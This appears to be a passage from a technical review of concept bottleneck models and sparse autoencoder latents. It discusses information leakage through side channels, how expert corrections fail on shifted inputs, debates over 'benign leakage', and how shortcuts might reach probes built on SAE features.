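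| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Joint CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM, with side channel | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |

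The side channel added less than three points with all the concepts, but 13 to 22 with few concepts. Part of such a gain may disappear on new data, because a side channel can carry information about the background as easily as any other information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this: deleting concepts helped less in the version with a second classifier on the full activations.

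Kalampalikis and colleagues limit how much the side channel contributes and let each concept influence only the classes a person has linked it to. They report accuracy similar to an ordinary network's, even when concepts are missing. The limit may reduce reliance on a shortcut in the side channel, but it doesn't identify the shortcut.

These remedies don't repair a detector that has learned the shortcut. If every black-winged bird in training is over water and every other bird is over land, a black-wing detector that responds only to water can satisfy Almudévar and colleagues' penalty perfectly, and rounding its scores doesn't help.

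### Corrections on shifted inputs

Concept models also let an expert correct a concept by hand while the model is in use. A radiologist who sees bone spurs that the model missed can set that concept to "present", and the label predictor then recalculates its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that such corrections can fail on shifted inputs, a problem they call leakage poisoning, so experts cannot always make up for unreliable detectors this way.

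In an ordinary CBM, a correction replaces the concept's score with a fixed value. Once an expert has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same values for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so accuracy is the same for both. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector computed from the image, which can carry information the concept list lacks. A correction switches from the "absent" vector to the "present" one, but both come from the same noisy image, so the label predictor still receives distorted information after an expert has corrected every concept.

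Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus a part that depends on the image:

concept vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at *p* = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5.

When the images were noisy, corrections helped MixCEM much more than they helped concept embedding models, by up to about 48% on the animal task with few concepts. Without corrections, MixCEM was still fragile. On the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%. The concept embedding model's accuracy with the same noise was 24.1%.

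MixCEM's rule assumes that the detector becomes uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. This makes sense for noise, but a detector that has learned a shortcut may be confidently wrong on a new background. Even so, on TravelingBirds with few concepts, MixCEM did better than the models Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared it with, and after all concepts were corrected, it was over ten points ahead of the most closely related model. With the full list of concepts and no corrections, a model based on fixed concept vectors did better than MixCEM.

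### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete. It can be benign if the leftover part of the representation contains all the information about the label that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and if the information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes (localisation). To encourage this, he adds a loss on the label predicted after all concepts are set to their true values.

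He tested this on the bird task with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed entries was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and detected the named concepts about equally well. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent CBM, compared with 2.01 without the added loss. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.45.

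The overlap shows that the model uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but it doesn't show how much else the model uses. Since both models detect the concepts about equally well, most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from the other 500 entries.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a general problem of neural networks. For a classifier meant to avoid shortcuts, that concession matters more than the rest of the argument. Sufficiency concerns information about the label in the training distribution, where the background can be as informative as a missing bird concept. A representation could therefore meet both conditions and still give the label predictor a shortcut.

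Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that a correction can increase the error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

For example, suppose a model must predict *C* + 10*W*, where *C* is a named concept, *W* is an unnamed one, and each is independently 0 or 1. The leftover entry records whether *W* differs from the detector's answer for *C*. If both are 1, the right answer is 11. But suppose the detector gives 0 for *C*. The leftover entry is then "different", so the model computes *W* as 1 and predicts 10. If an expert then corrects *C* to 1, the leftover entry is still "different", so the model computes *W* as 0 and predicts 1. The correction increases the error from 1 to 10.

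Verghese and colleagues found that corrections did more harm when concept lists were less complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss reduced the harm when every concept was corrected, but didn't reliably prevent it when only some were, which is more likely in practice. An extra penalty on corrections that increase the loss reduced the harm substantially. These experiments tested corrections, so they don't show whether either loss makes a model rely less on shortcuts.

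### SAE latents

A latent's strength could also carry information that its description leaves out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common SAE design that sets a latent to zero below a threshold and otherwise keeps its exact value. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A latent can roughly meet this definition and still be somewhat stronger in questions than in instructions.

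A latent may also stand for more than one concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that an SAE can use fewer active latents by representing "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle" separately. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model of merged concepts, a latent for one concept also responded about 30% as strongly to another.

Espinosa Zarlenga makes the comparison with SAEs himself. He treats localisation as a formal version of the aim that each latent respond to one concept, and regards steering with such latents as a form of benign leakage.

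Extending this to probes is an inference, not a measured result. Ordinary SAE training doesn't use the probe's labels, so it can't widen a gap between strengths to help the probe, as joint training of a CBM can. But the probe can use a gap that already exists. If two latents represent nearly the same concept and one is slightly stronger in questions, the probe could subtract one from the other to recover the question format, much as the label predictor recovered the background from wings and tails. A strict limit on the number of latents would leave fewer opportunities for this.

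Such leakage is harder to measure here than in a CBM, because latents have descriptions but usually no true labels. One indirect test is to replace each latent's strength with 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't, then refit the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they made pooled latents binary, so the strengths seem to contain useful information. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as how violent a text is. If the binary probe did worse on data like the training set but better after a distribution shift, that would suggest the strengths had been carrying a shortcut.
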